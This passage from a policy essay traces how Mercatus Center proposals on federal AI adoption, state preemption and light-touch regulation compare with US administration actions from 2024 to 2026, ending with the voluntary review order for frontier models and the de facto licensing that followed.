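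Mittelsteadt asked OMB to have agencies teach staff at every level what AI can do beyond chatbots. He also proposed a channel for the people who write code and contracts to report obstructive rules to officials who could change them. He wanted agencies to measure how much their staff used AI. Agencies already had to list their AI systems each year, but these lists include tools that nobody uses and don't show whether staff rely too heavily on a system.

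OMB issued its final guidance in 2024, and Mittelsteadt was disappointed. In *Lost in (Machine) Translation* (2024), he calculated that most agencies with AI systems would have to meet 15 additional process requirements. OMB replaced the guidance in April 2025, shortly before Ball arrived at the White House. The new version still required testing and risk assessment for systems that could seriously affect people's rights or safety. Chilson and Smith had asked in March for agencies' chief AI officers to concentrate on putting AI to use, and OMB also gave the officers that job.

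Part of what Mittelsteadt wanted had happened before the plan came out, and the White House cited the lighter rules in the plan as an achievement. It also recommended further steps. A council of chief AI officers would coordinate agencies' use of AI, and agencies could lend one another specialist staff. GSA would run a "procurement toolbox" that let agencies choose easily among several companies' models. Every federal employee whose work could benefit from an advanced language model would get access to one, with training.

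The training resembles Mittelsteadt's proposal, though training is an obvious thing to provide with new software. His more distinctive idea, measuring how deeply staff use AI, is not among the plan's recommendations for civilian agencies. Under the plan, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies would compare their adoption of AI with that of rival countries.

In August 2025, GSA opened USAi, a platform where agencies can try models from several developers. The vendor requirements on political bias apply to many agency purchases of such models and may slow them down.

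The available adoption figures show why Mittelsteadt wanted better measurements. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in July 2025 that the number of AI uses at 11 agencies had risen from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. Uses of generative AI, which produces text or images, rose from 32 to 282. The plan cannot have caused this growth, which came before it. The auditors also counted uses, so a chatbot open to a whole department may add no more to the total than a program that one office runs once a month.

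### Few new rules, and the states

Mittelsteadt preferred to regulate conduct because technology changes faster than people's ideas of wrongdoing. Fraud has been illegal for centuries, and a law against it applies whether the fraudster uses a letter or a language model, but a rule about how developers build models may be out of date within a year or two. He particularly opposed making developers certify that a model is free of risk before release. In his advice to the states, Ball compared much of the government's approach to holding electricity producers liable for what customers do with their appliances.

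Both scholars also wanted the government to act. Mittelsteadt asked for more staff for the national database of software vulnerabilities and for research into tools that detect AI-generated content. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025), which lists Mercatus among Ball's affiliations, proposed a new, voluntary system for certifying developers of the most advanced models. Private organisations, authorised and overseen by the government, would certify the developers. In return, people harmed by a customer's misuse of a model could not sue its developer.

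Ball's proposal would give developers more certainty but less reason to prevent misuse. The certifiers would have to supply that reason instead, and if developers can choose among certifiers, they may choose the least demanding, so the scheme would depend heavily on government oversight of the certifiers. Chilson and Smith similarly suggested exempting developers who followed a set of light-touch practices from other requirements. The White House included neither scheme in the plan.

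Most of the argument over new rules was about the states. By the end of February 2025, state legislatures were considering more than 700 AI bills, according to Chilson and Smith. The R Street Institute argued that large companies could cope with 50 sets of rules but start-ups could not. It asked the administration to work with Congress on preemption, or at least on a "learning period moratorium", a temporary halt to new AI regulation. Congress had taken similar steps before, restricting taxes on internet access in 1998 and holding back federal rules on commercial human spaceflight in 2004.

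Three weeks before the plan came out, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill. In the plan, the White House instead recommended that agencies with discretionary AI funding consider each state's "AI regulatory climate" and limit the funding if the state's rules might make it less effective. It also said the federal government should not interfere with "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation", but did not explain how to tell a prudent law from a burdensome one.

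This recommendation resembles the Abundance Institute's filing more than anything from Mercatus. Chilson and Smith had asked for guidance on when a state's AI laws would make it ineligible for federal funds, and they named the chip factory subsidies and the BEAD broadband programme. In April, Ball advised state officials to update and harmonise their existing laws, and he did not mention penalties.

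Mittelsteadt objected that the funds at stake were too small to change state law. That seems right for the money the plan covers, since a state that believes its AI law protects residents from discrimination or fraud is unlikely to repeal it for a research grant. The objection is weaker against Trump's order of 11 December 2025. In it he told the Commerce Department to withhold part of BEAD's budget of about $42 billion from states with AI laws it considers onerous. He also told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. Chilson and Smith had also asked for legal action, but they wanted federal support for private lawsuits arguing that state AI laws unconstitutionally burden trade between states.

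### The March 2026 framework

Withholding money from states and suing them are uncertain ways to get a single national policy, and only Congress can override state law nationwide. On 20 March 2026 the administration released its National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, a set of recommendations for a federal law. In *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Strikes the Right Balance*, McGarry (2026) welcomed the framework as an answer to what he called heavy-handed regulation in states such as California, Colorado and New York.

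Satya Marar, a research fellow at Mercatus, was more critical. In Truth on the Market's *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks* (2026), he supported a federal baseline but thought the framework left important gaps, including on privacy. Congress had considered but not passed the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a national privacy bill that Marar thought burdensome. He warned that similar bills could return if Congress did not agree on a workable standard. His position shows that people who want few rules can still want a federal law, because without one somebody else may regulate the subject later.

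Marar also discussed worker training. The administration wanted existing education and apprenticeship programmes to include AI, without new regulation. He linked this to the plan's recommendation that the Treasury treat many employer-paid AI courses as a tax-free benefit. He suggested going further with other tax reforms, drawing on the work of his Mercatus colleague Revana Sharfuddin.

### Controls on new models

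By the end of May the administration seemed to be changing its mind about light regulation. The Washington Examiner opinion article *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (2026) described infighting over how to deal with AI and reported that some officials wanted to regulate it "like an FDA drug". Drug companies must show that a product is safe and effective before selling it, a requirement close to the advance certification that Mittelsteadt had called impossible for AI.

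In June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which Liu (2026) calls the first federal review framework for frontier AI models. Developers can voluntarily give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and Trump stated in the order that the framework creates no licensing requirement. The framework has some basis in the plan, which recommended national security evaluations of advanced models alongside its chapter on cutting red tape.

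The government soon showed that it could stop a release by other means. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October, Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) described these interventions as, in practice, a licensing system.

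That description is fair even though no law requires a licence. Developers have a strong reason to grant early access because they now know that officials can take their products off the market. For companies, this may be worse than a formal licence, which would normally come with published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework. Abbott's argument that vague rules scare firms away from useful projects applies even more strongly to rules that firms cannot read.

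Mercatus's approach of punishing misconduct afterwards works when the harm is limited and a court can identify who did it. If a model could help thousands of people break into computer systems, prosecuting them later would not undo the damage, so officials may reasonably want to test the model first. Mittelsteadt's brief leaves some room for this, since he wanted the government to study AI-related cyber threats and respond quickly to new evidence. But he also wanted companies to know which rules applied to them, and in 2026 the developers of the most advanced models did not know this.
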